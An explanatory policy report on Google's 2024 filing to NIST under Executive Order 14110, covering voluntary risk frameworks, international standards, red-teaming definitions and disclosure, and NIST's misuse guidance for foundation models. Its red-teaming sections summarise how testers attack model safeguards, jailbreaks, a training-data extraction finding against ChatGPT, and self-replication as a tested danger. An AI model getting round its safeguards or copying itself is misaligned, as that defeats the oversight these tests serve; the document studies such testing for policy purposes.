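# Google's February 2024 Response to NIST's Request for Information under Executive Order 14110

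## What NIST asked and what Google filed

On February 2, 2024, Google filed comments on AI policy with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department that writes voluntary technical guidance. Three months earlier, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order required NIST to produce a large amount of guidance in about nine months, so NIST asked the public for advice on how to manage the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video), how to test models for dangerous behavior, and how to mark their output. Google had a direct commercial stake in these subjects. More than 200 companies, associations, universities and private citizens replied to the request.

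### What the order required

Biden assigned the work to the Secretary of Commerce in Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Secretary was to act through NIST's director on the section 4.1 tasks. NIST later sought advice on five tasks. The deadlines below are calculated as 240 or 270 days from October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed the order.

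| Section | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i)(A) | A companion for generative AI to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), NIST's voluntary 2023 framework for managing AI risks | July 26, 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | An initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially harmful ones | July 26, 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(ii) | Guidelines for red-teaming, which is structured adversarial testing to find flaws in an AI system | July 26, 2024 |
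| 4.5(a) | A report on ways to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content, meaning content that algorithms have generated or significantly altered | June 26, 2024 |
| 11(b) | A plan for working with other countries on AI standards | July 26, 2024 |

NIST's guidance is not binding by itself, but other parts of the order would have given it more force. Large AI developers therefore had good reason to care about its wording. Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government on any "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a broadly capable model that could pose serious security risks, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Those reports had to include results from red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (or 10^23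 for models trained mainly on biological sequences). Section 4.3 told the Secretary of Homeland Security to build the AI RMF into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and told other officials to work towards making those guidelines mandatory. Section 4.5 asked the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider amending them in light of the guidance on synthetic content.

These links lasted less than fifteen months, until President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He did not cancel NIST's documents in that order, but he told two of his policy directors to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

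The Trump administration also changed the AI Safety Institute within NIST (US AISI). Biden had established it in November 2023, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The institute hosted some of the work under the order, including a draft on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models that NIST (2025) listed among its products. On June 3, 2025, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In slides from that month, however, NIST (2025) described CAISI as still part of NIST and as industry's primary contact in government for testing commercial AI systems.

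### The request for information

NIST issued a request for information (RFI), a notice in which an agency asks the public for advice before it drafts anything. Agencies often publish a draft first and then invite comments. In its announcement of December 19, 2023, NIST (2023) said the replies would inform guidance, which it would then release for further comment. For evaluation and red-teaming, NIST planned to combine the replies with the output of its existing public working group on generative AI. NIST also had a reason under the order to ask early, since Biden had set "consensus industry standards" as the aim of the section 4.1 guidelines, and finding a consensus would be hard without consulting the industry. A shortage of staff and money may also have played a part. Axios described NIST at the time as heavily burdened with AI duties and in desperate need of funding.

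The RFI appeared in the Federal Register on December 21, 2023. In it NIST (2023) grouped its questions under three assignments.

The assignment on safety and security was by far the largest. For the generative AI companion, NIST asked which risks the technology brings, from election interference to gender-based violence, and how to divide responsibility among a model's developer, the business that deploys it and its users. It also asked which kinds of documentation help whom, and what should count as an "incident". NIST sought test environments, metrics and methods for evaluating, among other things, whether a system worsens chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks or helps malicious hackers, and asked whether such methods still work over time and as uses change. It also asked when red-teaming is worth doing, what it misses, who should sit on a red team, whether small organizations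 can afford it, and whether to test a model, a whole system or a particular deployment.

NIST's questions on synthetic content covered provenance (where a piece of content came from and how it was changed), labels such as watermarks, and detection. NIST asked how well labels survive when someone edits the content and how easily a malicious user can get around them. It also asked how to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Another question was what changes when anyone can download a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output.

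The assignment on global standards covered topics ranging from terminology and data practices to facial recognition, international trade and who participates in standards bodies. NIST sought venues and partners as much as technical content, because the order required a plan for engagement abroad and did not direct NIST to write the standards itself.

The RFI contains 54 topics, counting only the main bullet points, and 29 of them are under safety and security. NIST capped replies at 25 pages in 12-point type or larger, so a respondent who covered every topic would have had less than half a page for each. NIST also stressed that it wanted "specific and actionable" information over general statements. Answering selectively was therefore sensible, and NIST allowed it. For example, *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments* (Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung, 2024), written for the Centre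 for the Governance of AI, a research institute, covers only dual-use foundation models.

Replying was voluntary. NIST put every reply on the public record and refused any comment that came with a request for confidentiality. This probably limited what the companies with the most relevant evidence could contribute, because a developer could support its advice with unpublished test results only if it was willing to make them public.

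The deadline was February 2, 2024, six weeks after the notice appeared, with Christmas and New Year in between. On January 9, twelve trade associations asked NIST for at least 60 more days. Their letter, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published as *Coalition Multi Trade NIST Extension Request* (2024), cited the complexity of the questions and the holiday timing. Both complaints were fair, but an extra 60 days would have moved the deadline to April 2, only twelve weeks before the synthetic content report was due at the White House, and Axios pointed out that delay could set back the order's whole timetable. NIST kept the date, as its *Reminder to Submit Comments by 2/2/2024* confirmed. The Chamber still objected to the pace in its own reply, *U.S. Chamber Comments on NIST's Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11*, warning that "haste can lead to sloppy and ill-informed policy developments".

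### The filing and its company

NIST's index of the comments lists Google fifth under the letter G, with the date February 2, 2024. Searches have found no copy of the filing, and the address where NIST would be expected to host it does not open, although NIST does host other replies from the same round, such as that of the trade association ITI (2024). The filing's signatory, length and structure are unconfirmed, as is which questions Google answered. If Google followed the rules, the filing has no more than 25 pages. Given NIST's confidentiality policy, it should contain nothing secret.

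In its survey of the comments, Axios reported Google's recommendation that a generative AI risk framework be a general roadmap, compatible with the global standards then in development.

Google's February 2024 filing is easy to confuse with other documents. The Federal Register notice told people to search for docket NIST-2023-0309, but the comments are in docket NIST-2023-0009. That number closely resembles NTIA-2023-0009, a docket of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency. Google commented there too, and its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), dated March 27, deals with models whose weights are widely available. Well before the order, Google had also written to NIST twice about AI risk, while the agency was drawing up the original AI RMF. Google (2021) answered the opening request for information on that framework, and Google's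 *Request for Information* (2022) supported a voluntary and flexible one.

Axios put the number of responses at 202 on February 5, 2024, the first Monday after the February 2 deadline. NIST's index, last updated on March 11, has 242 entries, with one company, Checkfor.ai, listed twice. Only twelve entries are dated after the deadline, so late replies explain little of the gap. It more likely arose because NIST needed some weeks to post all the responses.

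Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI also filed responses, as did eight of the twelve trade associations that had wanted more time. So did civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center and AI safety organizations such as Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety. Twenty US states sent a joint comment. The list of respondents also includes hospitals, banks, a nurses' union, record labels, Greenpeace and dozens of individuals, and thirteen of its entries are anonymous. Google presumably had more resources to prepare its filing than most of the others did.

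### Telling influence from agreement

A match between Google's advice and the guidance NIST later published is, on its own, weak evidence that Google influenced NIST. Both were working from the same order and the same questions, and they could have reached the same conclusions independently. Three checks help distinguish influence from coincidence.

Advice that appears in NIST's later guidance may have come from the order or the RFI rather than from a company's response. The RFI is so broad that it contained a great deal of sensible advice before anyone replied. For example, if a company urged NIST to consider whether watermarks survive editing, and NIST's guidance then discussed that, the company may have changed nothing, because NIST had already raised the point in December 2023.

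Many other respondents made similar requests on the themes that Axios picked out. IBM and Salesforce also wanted rules that work across borders, and Meta and Amazon asked NIST to build on existing standards work. Google had supported a flexible framework in 2022, and in February 2024 the American Action Forum, a think tank, asked NIST to prioritize flexibility (*Comments for the Record*, 2024).

In a May 7, 2024 notice requesting comments on four draft documents, NIST (2024) stated that three of them "were informed by responses" to the RFI: the generative AI companion, the synthetic content report and the global standards plan. The fourth, on secure software development, grew out of a January workshop. NIST named no respondents, so the notice is good evidence that it used the responses collectively but doesn't show whose responses mattered.

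The case that Google influenced NIST would be strong if NIST adopted an idea that was missing from the order and the RFI, that only Google proposed, and that NIST attributed to Google. Advice that doesn't meet all three conditions may still have had an effect. If ten companies, including Google, ask for the same thing, NIST may listen because so many asked. The evidence would then support a claim about the industry's influence, but it would be impossible to separate out Google's share.

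## Google's advice on a generative AI risk framework and global standards

Axios reported only one recommendation from Google's filing, a general roadmap compatible with emerging global standards. This recommendation relates to two parts of the RFI. In the part on a generative AI companion to the AI RMF, NIST asked which standards and industry practices organizations already used to apply the framework to generative AI, and where the gaps were. In the part on global standards, it asked how to get international standards adopted and how to tell whether American engagement abroad was having the desired effects.

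### Roadmaps, rules and crosswalks

The AI RMF divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policy and assign responsibility), map (work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), measure (test for those harms) and manage (decide what to do about them). NIST lets each organization set its own numerical thresholds for risk.

As a hypothetical example, a regulator's prescriptive rule could forbid the release of any chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in more than one in a thousand test conversations. A developer following a roadmap would instead choose and document its own test and limit, and name someone with the power to stop the release. This flexibility suits a technology with many uses, since a hospital and a video game studio have little reason to share a limit. However, two developers could both follow the roadmap faithfully and still release products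 that differ greatly in safety.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, assessments and reviews through which an organization controls its AI work. An outside auditor can certify an organization against it, as the trade association ITI pointed out in its reply to the RFI. The certificate covers how the organization manages AI, so it doesn't show that a particular model is safe.

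A crosswalk is a table that lists the items of one framework next to the matching items of another. A company that has assessed the impact of its AI system to earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can use a crosswalk to see which parts of the AI RMF that assessment also addresses and which parts it still has to work on. A match only means that both documents deal with the same subject, so a company that satisfies one may still fall short on the other.

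NIST was making crosswalks before it issued the RFI. NIST (2024) listed one with AI Verify, Singapore's AI testing framework, under November 2023 in a timeline of its AI work. ITI asked NIST to keep producing crosswalks wherever it could not use an international standard directly.

Google has since used both frameworks commercially. Google Cloud announced that it had earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and told customers that this gave them further assurance about its AI services. In a progress report, Google (2025) also listed certificates for the Gemini app and Google Workspace, and a "mature" rating for Google Cloud AI from an outside evaluation that covered both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. A company that sells the same service in dozens of countries saves a lot of work if it can use the same evidence in all of them.

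### What other companies asked for

Meta, Amazon and IBM wanted much the same as Google, but their differences would have mattered in drafting the companion. Meta told NIST to concentrate on filling gaps around generative AI and to use industry's existing standards processes and partnerships, Axios reported. That implies a fairly short document covering only what is new about the technology. Amazon asked NIST to base its guidance on "relevant technical standards that currently exist", while Google, in Axios's paraphrase, recommended looking to standards still in development. NIST can cite specific clauses of a finished standard, but guidance that must fit unfinished standards has to stay general or change whenever they do. This may be part of why Google wanted a roadmap, although Axios did not report its reasons.

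IBM emphasized harmonizing standards globally. The passage Axios quoted from IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, is about AI augmenting human judgement and would have given NIST little to use in drafting.

Trade associations were sometimes more specific. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) advised NIST to identify existing standards, record them in the companion, and add material only for risks unique to generative AI. SIIA named ISO/IEC 42001 as one standard to rely on where appropriate.

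Anthropic instead wanted NIST to spend its limited resources on a standardized benchmark for generative AI systems. A shared benchmark would leave companies less freedom than a roadmap does, because outsiders could compare their results directly.

### Google's position before 2024

Google had been advising NIST on AI standards since at least June 2019, when it filed *Request for Information (RFI)* (2019), on a plan for federal engagement in AI standards. It made its fullest early case for flexibility in August 2021, as NIST began work on the AI RMF. Google argued that self-regulation and co-regulation, within the limits set by existing sector-specific rules, were the most effective way to handle many AI problems, and that static regulation could not keep up. It backed NIST's plan for a voluntary framework and suggested modeling it on the agency's earlier cybersecurity and privacy frameworks.

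That document also contained the international half of the 2024 recommendation. Google asked NIST to align the AI RMF with the work of the ISO/IEC committee on AI and to consider the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It warned that a fragmented approach could slow development and keep new products out of some countries. It also noted that under the EU's draft AI Act, companies could show compliance through certification to international standards.

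By April 2022 NIST had a draft framework, and Google's comments became much more detailed. Google repeated its support for flexibility and asked NIST to align the framework explicitly with ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and ISO 23894, a forthcoming standard on AI risk. It objected to the word "accuracy", which has a narrow technical meaning in the field, and found it confusing that NIST divided trustworthiness into technical, socio-technical and guiding principles.

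Google wanted more guidance from NIST on some points. It complained that the draft offered little practical help on assessing fairness, and it asked NIST to clarify who is responsible for what when one company builds a general-purpose system and another modifies it. The developer often can't see how the system behaves in use, and the business deploying it depends on the developer's documentation. Google was therefore open to quite specific guidance, as long as companies could decide how to balance competing aims in their own products.

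Some of these 2022 comments can be checked against the final AI RMF, released in January 2023. NIST dropped the three-part division, adapted its definition of risk from ISO 31000, and kept accuracy as a term. Because the requests were so specific, the match is closer than any available for the 2024 filing. But other commenters may have made the same requests, and ISO 31000 was an obvious source for anyone writing about risk.

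Google took the same position with the White House in the summer of 2023. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that Google and IBM called for full implementation of the AI RMF and strongly opposed a single new "super regulator" for AI. By February 2024, Google had held the position that Axios reported for about two and a half years and was applying it to generative AI.

### What NIST published

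NIST released a draft of the companion on April 29, 2024. The law firm Hogan Lovells described it as a list of 12 risks followed by a matrix of 400 actions developers could take. The risks included easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a lower barrier to hacking, and the production of hateful content.

In July, NIST published the final version as the *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). It kept 12 risks but cut the number of suggested actions to just over 200. NIST uses the word "profile" for a version of the AI RMF adapted to a particular technology or setting, and it tied each action to one of the framework's four functions. One action is to set minimum performance thresholds and check them before approving a system for deployment. Another is to plan for halting a system whose risks are unacceptable. NIST leaves each organization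 to decide what the thresholds should be and when risks become unacceptable.

The Profile is a roadmap in the sense that matters most to a company, since NIST suggests the steps and the company sets the limits. It contains more than 200 actions, so "general" describes it less well. Cutting the number of actions from 400 made the Profile easier to use but no less prescriptive, because the longer draft was also voluntary.

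Google has a weak claim to having shaped the Profile under the previous section's test for influence. The order called for a companion to the AI RMF, which is voluntary and flexible, so the Profile was always likely to be voluntary and flexible too. Many other companies were also asking for this.

The second round of public comments doesn't support Google's claim either. NIST's index of comments on the draft Profile lists Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google. Google may have been content with the draft, or may have left commenting to a trade association. ITI, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association all filed comments, as did SIIA (2024), which has nearly 400 member companies. Industry comments may have led NIST to halve the list of actions, but there is no sign that Google's were among them.

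The international half of Google's recommendation corresponds to a separate document, NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5, 2024). NIST published a draft in April and the final version in July. It is unclear whether Google commented on the draft, because the only entry under G in NIST's index for the draft, dated June 2, has no name.

The plan followed the principles of the AI RMF and of the government's national strategy for technical standards, as the order had required. Its scope included the research needed before a standard is possible, wider participation in standards work, and conformity assessment (checking that a product or organization meets a standard). It was a plan for taking part in other bodies' work and did not itself make any frameworks compatible. Dunietz, Tabassi and colleagues (2024), who wrote it, promised an implementation plan for what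 NIST and other agencies would do over the next 180 days.

The plan also agrees with Google's advice, but this is little evidence that Google influenced it, since the order had already called for the plan and other respondents also wanted international alignment.

The standards work survived the change of administration. In April 2025, three months after President Trump revoked the order, Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) reissued the plan with only minor editorial changes. They recorded that NIST had received 57 comments on the original draft. NIST also began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can use as a starting point. For the zero draft on AI testing, NIST proposed an overarching framework that would integrate with current and future ISO/IEC standards. This is closer than the plan to what Google had recommended, because it builds compatibility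 into the text from the start.

### The dispute over voluntary guidance

Flexible guidance lets a developer choose its own test and its own limit, which gives it an obvious incentive to choose ones it can pass. NIST also has no power to punish a developer that ignores the guidance. Several groups that replied to the same RFI wanted something firmer. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer advocacy group, argued that voluntary standards would ultimately need enforceable rules behind them, ideally under an independent and expert federal regulator. Google and IBM had opposed a similar arrangement the previous summer.

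Public Knowledge also wanted the largest companies held to the highest standards but kept from dominating the process of writing them and using it to shut out competitors. Serving on drafting committees takes staff time, which Google can spare more easily than a start-up can, so relying on consensus standards may favor Google even if every standard is voluntary.

The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said that the AI RMF lacked guidance on which risks are unacceptable and asked NIST to supply some. Google had noticed the same gap in 2022, when it wrote that there was little common understanding of how organizations should set risk thresholds. NIST only partly addressed this gap in the Profile, where it told organizations to have a plan for unacceptable risks but did not define them.

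Google's best reply is that nobody yet knew enough to write good rules. In 2021 it had pointed out that few widely accepted metrics existed for comparing the risks and benefits of AI systems, and that those risks vary greatly between applications. A legal limit based on a bad test could remain in force after the test was discredited. Google also argued that refusing to use an imperfect system may be irresponsible if it does better than current practice at a life-saving task.

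Independent evidence supported the point about measurement. Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), from a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, cited a House science committee letter that described AI safety methods as contested and lacking scientific validity. But this weakens the case for voluntary guidance too, because if the tests are too poor to support a legal limit, they also can't show that a company has managed its own risks well.

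Another reply is that NIST was the wrong target, because it writes guidance and cannot regulate AI companies. *CAP Comment Recommends Key Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2024), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, allowed for this by accepting a voluntary framework as a first step, but insisted that such a framework could not replace regulation.

That was a reasonable compromise in February 2024, when NIST's guidance could still become binding through the order. After the revocation, the critics' complaint that companies could ignore the Profile became harder to answer.

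### Google's requests in 2025

The Trump administration asked for comments on a new AI Action Plan by March 15, 2025. In its reply, Google still preferred to build on what already exists. It wanted "a risk-based approach to AI applications based on existing regulations" instead of a new set of laws, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Google also asked for balanced export controls, partnerships with national laboratories, continued access to data for AI training, and federal pre-emption of state AI laws, meaning federal law would override them. In its summary, Google put investment first, including policy reforms to meet AI's growing energy needs.

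Fifty sets of state rules are awkward for a company in the same way as the fragmented national rules Google complained about in 2021, but pre-emption is a much stronger remedy than a crosswalk. A crosswalk leaves each framework in place and makes it easier to satisfy several at once, while pre-emption removes the state rules. If Congress pre-empted state rules without passing a new AI law, companies would face existing regulation plus whatever voluntary guidance they chose to follow. Critics of the 2024 approach would have good reason to object, because state law was one of the remaining possible sources of enforceable rules.

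Many respondents still wanted to extend existing frameworks when NIST next asked about a new kind of AI risk. In March 2026, NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The first takeaway in Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) was that NIST should extend the existing regime rather than build a new one.

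## Red-teaming and model evaluation

Google's advice on testing is better documented than its advice on risk frameworks because researchers at Carnegie Mellon University quoted parts of the filing in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The paper reviews the replies to the RFI as part of a wider study of how companies test their models. The quotations show that Google wanted a clearer definition of red-teaming, outside testing only in some circumstances, and little obligation to publish results. Feffer and colleagues object to the last two positions and chose passages that illustrate their argument, so Google may have added qualifications that they did not quote.

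### What counts as red-teaming

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines AI red-teaming as organized testing for weaknesses in a system, often in a controlled setting and with the system's developers. It says that dedicated teams usually do this work by acting as attackers, and that they might find flaws such as discriminatory output, unforeseen behavior and the potential for misuse.

The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who modeled the Soviet Union's behavior. The definition in Executive Order 14110 covers far more than imitating one adversary. It could include trying to break into a company's servers to steal a model, trying to get racist remarks out of a chatbot, or checking whether a model gives novices useful help with a biological weapon. Each of these needs different testers and a different measure of success.

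Red-teaming and benchmarks are both forms of evaluation. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so the scores are comparable. A red team adapts to the model's replies and may find failures that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but two red teams can reach different conclusions about the same model.

Until NIST issued its red-teaming guidance, Executive Order 14110 required developers of dual-use foundation models to report any red-team results on four dangers: easier access to biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

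NIST's RFI listed twelve topics on red-teaming. One was what internal and external review red-teaming needs at each stage of a system's life. Another was how developers could share information with outside testers while protecting intellectual property, privacy and security.

### Google's advice

Google complained that using "red-teaming" as a "catch-all" for many kinds of safety testing is "confusing and potentially counter-productive". Many companies and civil society groups also found the order's definition vague, and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked for global standards with aligned definitions. Under a broader definition, large developers might also have to report more test results to the government.

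Google wanted NIST's guidelines to require or recommend external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible". Feffer and colleagues read this as caution about using outside experts in general, and they accuse technology companies of deflecting their responsibilities. But Google's request concerns only what NIST should ask of companies, and it leaves Google free to bring in outsiders whenever it likes. Feffer and colleagues make a stronger criticism when they point out that Google did not explain how to judge feasibility. The developer controls access to its model, so without agreed criteria it could call a test infeasible simply because it did not want to grant access.

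Google had promised more than this in July 2023, when it and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. These included external red-teaming by independent experts for all major public releases of new models within the commitments' scope. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) sets a fairly strict test for that promise. A company must describe what the outside team did, and paying members of the public for reporting bugs does not count. Google could keep its own promise and still oppose a general recommendation, since NIST was also writing for small developers, but cost is a weaker objection for Google than for a start-up.

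Google drew its advice on disclosure from cybersecurity. It asked NIST to give developers time to fix a vulnerability before testers publish their findings. It also suggested that many vulnerabilities need not become public unless users need to act, for example by installing an update, or an attacker has already used them to harm people.

Keeping flaws private works reasonably well for ordinary software. Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, and once a company has repaired it on its own servers, customers may have little need to know. It works less well for AI models because the flaws often remain. Feffer and colleagues found that vulnerabilities mostly persisted even when researchers reported them to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A hospital choosing a model would want to know which weaknesses the developer can't remove and which risks the testers didn't examine.

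Nasr and colleagues discovered that ChatGPT could reveal its training data and told OpenAI 90 days before publishing, following the norm that Google recommended. OpenAI made changes only after the paper came out, so publicity seems to have achieved more than private notice did. This is only one case, and OpenAI may have been working on a fix in the meantime.

Google also asked for guidance on the legal and technical limits of testing in sensitive areas. The request was reasonable, because someone who tests whether a model will generate child sexual abuse material may break the law if it does, and a developer cannot resolve that problem alone.

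### Google's own testing

Google's filing describes an AI Red Team that drew on the practices of the company's conventional security red team and attacked both standalone generative models and products that contained them. Such testing produces a list of weaknesses for engineers to fix, which may help explain why Google's advice on disclosure resembles the rules for software bugs.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had automated much of the testing for harmful content for an earlier language model called Gopher. One language model writes test questions, the model under test answers them, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags the offensive replies. This method can cover far more questions than human testers could write, but the classifier recognizes only the kinds of offense in its training data. DeepMind published examples of the harmful replies but not the full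 results.

Testers usually need full access to a model's parameters for this method, according to Feffer and colleagues, so an outside group with an ordinary customer account generally couldn't repeat it. This partly supports Google's point about feasibility, but whether to grant deeper access is as much a commercial decision as a technical one.

Dangerous-capability evaluation estimates what a model could help someone do, such as find exploitable flaws in software. The results may be alarming even if every safeguard works. Shevlane and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, argued in 2023 that developers should combine internal and external evaluations of this kind with red-teaming and a strong security response. Google's researchers were thus more welcoming to outside evaluators than the company was in the passages quoted from the filing.

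In separate comments to NTIA in March 2024, Google called for a "high bar for evaluations" and for developers to address safety before deployment. It wanted developers to tailor their tests to the risks of each openly available model, much as it had asked NIST for "flexible" red-teaming guidelines.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They found no agreement on what the exercises were for, who should take part or what to report afterwards.

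The teams consisted of selected experts, crowds of workers or volunteers, or language models. Crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while testing in two of the other exercises lasted six or seven months. Time affected the results. Some crowd workers kept attacking the same weak spot because it reliably produced harmful answers, and left harder problems untouched. Developers released specific examples of harmful behavior in only half the cases, including one in which Anthropic published a full set of 38,961 attacks.

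Every exercise exposed problematic behavior, and none led the developer to withhold its model. The fixes may have been good enough, but developers described them too vaguely for outsiders to tell. Another possible explanation is that employees may hesitate to recommend blocking their employer's product, while outside testers who recommend it may lack the authority to stop the release.

The researchers also surveyed 104 papers. Of these, 69 dealt only with output whose harm is open to dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with clearer dangers, such as leaks of private information. The variety of methods led Feffer and colleagues to conclude that the research community had no shared definition of red-teaming. This result was partly due to their search, which included papers on "jailbreaks" (ways around a model's safeguards) as well as on red-teaming, but the search does not explain the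 disagreement among the six exercises.

They applied their harshest phrase, "security theater", to treating red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI safety, but did not dismiss the practice itself. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Feffer and colleagues recommended that developers report at least the resources they used, whether the exercise met its goals, what they changed as a result and which other evaluations they ran. Google's security argument hardly applies to such a report, because a developer could write one without publishing a working attack. The cost of testing seems especially safe to disclose, yet Feffer and colleagues found no complete figure for any of the six exercises.

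### What other respondents wanted

Many replies to the RFI showed the same disagreement as the one between Google and its critics. Intel suggested starting with technical experts and professional red-teamers, then adding specialists in other subjects as needed, to control costs. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, wanted independent audits and red-teaming, and tools to help outsiders do them. The Center for AI Safety recommended that red teams include people who resemble a system's expected users.

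The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonprofit research organization, asked in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that outside testers have sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. IAPS thought developers should provide this access, whereas Google treated access mainly as a limit on what outsiders could do.

OpenAI's experience suggests that outside testing was feasible for a large developer by 2024. The company had used external red teams since launching the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). OpenAI also told NIST that it tested ChatGPT again when it changed the product's interface, even if the underlying model stayed the same. Several respondents wanted NIST to distinguish testing a model from testing the whole system around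 it.

Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced models for dangerous behavior, asked NIST to define auditing, evaluation, benchmarking and red-teaming separately. Separate definitions would have addressed Google's complaint that "red-teaming" was used as a catch-all term. Anthropic wanted a standardized benchmark, which would not have settled what red-teaming means.

### NIST's draft on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute answered many of these questions in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), which it first released for comment in July 2024. The draft covers deliberate misuse, but not problems such as bias and factual errors. It has seven objectives, each with practices for developers.

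| Objective | Main practices |
|---|---|
| Anticipate misuse | List who might misuse the model and how, assess the harm, and estimate the model's capabilities before building it |
| Plan | Decide what level of risk is unacceptable and draw up a roadmap for managing it |
| Prevent theft | Assess who might steal the model, compare the risk with the organization's limits before development, and maintain adequate security |
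| Measure | Test dangerous capabilities and use red teams to attack the safeguards |
| Decide on deployment | Assess how each form of release affects misuse, add proportionate safeguards, and release only if the risk is under control |
| Respond after release | Monitor misuse, prepare for incidents, protect internal critics, support outside researchers and pay bounties for reported problems |
| Be transparent | Publish regular reports on misuse risks and disclose risk management practices |

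US AISI advised developers that they could begin with cheap automated tests. If a model clearly can't do the easy version of a dangerous task, the developer may not need to test the hard version. If the result is worrying or unclear, the developer should run more expensive and precise tests.

Red-teaming then checks the safeguards. A developer that wants to claim criminals could not use its model for cyberattacks should set the red team a goal in advance, give the team at least as much information as an attacker would have, and confirm that the team fails. If the testers have two weeks and a criminal could spend six months, the developer must allow for the difference when it interprets the result, and might make the testers' task easier to compensate.

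US AISI took a different position from Google on outside testers. It advised developers to rely on external experts who were "meaningfully independent" and had no incentives that conflicted with their task, and it did not limit this advice to cases where outside testing was necessary or technologically feasible. By July 2024, NIST's general recommendations included external red-teaming, which Google may have hoped to keep out.

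US AISI came closer to Google's advice on cybersecurity. It recommended that each developer publish a policy on how researchers should report vulnerabilities to the company and the public. It also called for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts. The reporting policy fits Google's request for an orderly process, although US AISI did not say how long developers should have to fix a problem. US AISI also did not adopt Google's view that many vulnerabilities could stay private. It wanted developers to publish the methods and results of pre-deployment tests in as much detail as public safety allowed.

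Even the closer match is weak evidence of Google's influence, because Meta and the research organization RAND had also urged NIST to learn from cybersecurity. NIST's index of replies also lists HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting vulnerabilities, and the Hacking Policy Council, both of which had obvious reasons to support such policies.

### The second draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published a revised version of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. The revision covers more of the industry but is less demanding of developers on several important points.

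The institute added suggestions for cloud providers, app stores, outside evaluators and other groups, and included appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It told developers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This avoids counting information that anyone could find in a library as a risk from the model, but it makes the result depend on the baseline. Each model in a series could look acceptable because it adds only a little risk, even if the total increase is large.

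US AISI also softened its advice on outside testers. Independence from the developer became one factor in choosing a red team, along with expertise, diversity of perspectives and a lack of conflicting incentives. This change brought the guidance closer to the flexibility Google had requested, since a developer could now choose a skilled internal team and still follow it.

A change to the red-teaming guidance may matter more. In July, developers had to verify that a well-resourced red team could not achieve misuse before they could call it unlikely. In January, US AISI asked them to "evaluate whether" such a team could succeed. Developers would still run the same exercise, but the red team's failure is no longer a condition for claiming that the model is safe. The institute also dropped the practice of setting an explicit level of unacceptable risk, and instead asked developers to match safeguards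 to expected capabilities.

It suggested disclosing a "high-level summary" of red-team results and allowed developers to share sensitive details only with national security authorities. It also advised them to consider when testers would tell the developer about a flaw relative to telling the public, and whether a rapid fix was technically feasible. This advice closely resembles Google's argument about time to repair vulnerabilities.

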